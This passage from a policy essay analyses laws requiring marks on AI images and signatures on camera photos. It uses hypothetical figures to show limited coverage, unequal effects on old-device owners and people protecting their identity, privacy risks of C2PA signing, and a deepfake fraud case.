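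A law can therefore greatly increase the share of AI images that are marked while leaving most deceptive ones unmarked. Suppose there are 1,000 genuine photographs and 1,000 AI images, 40 of them meant to deceive. Before the law, half of the harmless AI images and 10% of the deceptive ones have a detectable mark. The law raises those shares to 98% and 20%.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
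| Share of all AI images with a mark | 48% | 95% |
| Genuine photographs with no AI mark | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless AI images with no mark | 480 | 19 |
| Deceptive AI images with no mark | 36 | 32 |
| Chance that an unmarked image is AI-made | 34% | 5% |
| Chance that an unmarked image is deceptive AI | 2.4% | 3.0% |

The law nearly doubles average coverage, the usual measure of success, but an editor looking for fakes among the unmarked images still faces 32, down from 36. The chance in the last row rises only because the law removes harmless AI images from the unmarked group.

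The four extra deceptive images with marks are still worth catching. They probably come from careless people, such as a teenager who makes a fake picture of a classmate with whatever app is on his phone. The law will be more effective against deception where most of it is casual.

### When would cameras catch up?

Article 50 concerns AI content, so it does nothing to make signatures common on genuine photographs. California's camera rule does cover those photographs, and it requires marks by default, which should lead to far more use than an option people have to find. But it applies only to devices first produced for sale in the state from 2028. A phone model first sold in 2027 appears to be exempt for as long as shops sell it.

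Suppose manufacturers sell the Californian version everywhere and people replace a quarter of all phones each year. New models make up half of sales in 2028, 80% in 2029 and all sales after that. By the end of 2032, about 70% of phones would sign by default. If one owner in ten switched signing off and one signature in five was lost before the photo reached a viewer, coverage of new phone photos would be about 50%. A missing signature would then only double the odds that a photo is fake.

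That estimate is optimistic about losses, given what platforms do now, and it leaves out every photograph that already exists. The committee that analysed both Californian bills describes the state's plan as labelling AI content "fake" and "a significant portion of real content 'real'". Labelling a significant portion may be realistic, but the rest of the real content would have no label.

### The same people, again and again

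An average error rate can obscure how unevenly a rule against unsigned content would affect different groups. Suppose 10,000 genuine photographs come from three groups, and a platform hides every unsigned one.

| Source | Photographs | Share signed | Hidden by the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of recent phones | 9,500 | 99.5% | 48 |
| Owners of old devices | 300 | 0% | 300 |
| People protecting their identity | 200 | 10% | 180 |

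The platform wrongly hides only about 5% of genuine photographs, but the last two groups took 91% of the wrongly hidden ones. The rule hides almost all of these groups' genuine photographs, which nobody could tell from the platform's overall error rate alone.

Archives would be in much the same position as owners of old devices. WITNESS and its partners in documentary film started a project in November 2026 partly because people can dismiss authentic footage as AI-generated, which makes human rights abuses harder to document.

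Signing can also endanger people who are protecting their identity. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published in July 2026, illustrates this with seven fictional scenarios. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several at length. In one, a documentary maker installs editing software and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and she has never opened the panel where she could turn this off. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, then tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group, but the file includes her name.

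In another, an organisation documenting war crimes leaves names out of its files. But its footage carries the signature of a particular tool, as do the videos it publishes under its own name in safer places. Few people in the region use that tool, so a hostile government can link the footage to the organisation. WITNESS also describes a government that requires journalists to register with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. A government could do this without any change to the C2PA standard.

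Viewers can leave traces too. Depending on how a checking tool works, it may contact an outside server and record who checked which picture, when and from where.

These scenarios show what could happen, not how often it does. WITNESS isn't arguing against marks in general. It reports that its presenter at the Geneva launch called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust". In August, WITNESS supported SB 1000 while recommending changes.

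### Can signers stay anonymous?

C2PA mainly replies that signing should be opt-in and that people can redact sensitive details. Kaye and Dixon found limits to both. Some kinds of assertion can't be redacted, and C2PA concedes in its assessment of possible harms that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases. Under the standard, software makers should let people choose whether to sign, but a product or an employer can override that choice. C2PA also recognises in the assessment that malicious actors, possibly including states, could abuse the system.

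Better cryptography could help signers protect their identities. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) considers a photographer who wants to show that she works for a news agency without revealing which of its photographers she is. The agency doesn't want to know which photographer signed either, because a government could then force it to name her. Paquin explores ways to give signers anything from a pseudonym to full anonymity. The Pixel 10's single-use keys already offer one kind of anonymity.

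Even perfect anonymity would not help someone whose phone can't sign. Opting in is also a free choice only while people aren't penalized for not signing. Once nearly everyone signs, a witness must either disclose data she may not understand or be disbelieved.

Wider adoption would make signing safer for the war-crimes organisation, because using a tool with a million users identifies nobody. It would also put anyone who doesn't sign at a greater disadvantage, so a witness benefits from widespread signing only if she can sign safely herself.

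California's law bars AI companies' checking tools from revealing personal information without clear consent, and platforms don't have to display it. But the law's ban on stripping covers digital signatures, which it defines as identifying "the user or entity" that vouches for the information. The exemption for personal information applies to the duties to detect and display, and doesn't mention the ban. If the documentary maker posts her clip on a social network today, the platform will probably remove her name along with everything else, but from January it might have to keep a signature that names her.

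### The case for stronger mandates

Supporters of these laws point to the damage fakes already do. Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law* cites scams that use deepfakes. The legislative analyses describe a company in Hong Kong that lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call on which everyone else, including the chief financial officer, was fake.

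There is also a strong economic case for requiring new cameras to offer safe signing and requiring platforms to preserve the signatures. Camera makers, publishers and platforms have each been waiting for the others to act, and a mandate can get them all to act at once. It would also help honest signers long before signing became common.

The case for penalising unsigned pictures is much weaker. A rule requiring platforms to hide or demote them would hurt witnesses and archives from the first day. Forgers would adapt by stealing keys or photographing screens, so some fakes would carry signatures.

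A general marking law would not have helped much in Hong Kong either. It would have worked only if the scammers had used a generator that obeyed it and the employee's video software had checked for the mark. The company could have protected itself with a narrower rule that nobody transfers money without an order signed with a known key. It could have given a key to everyone authorized to order transfers, so refusing unsigned orders would not have excluded anyone honest.
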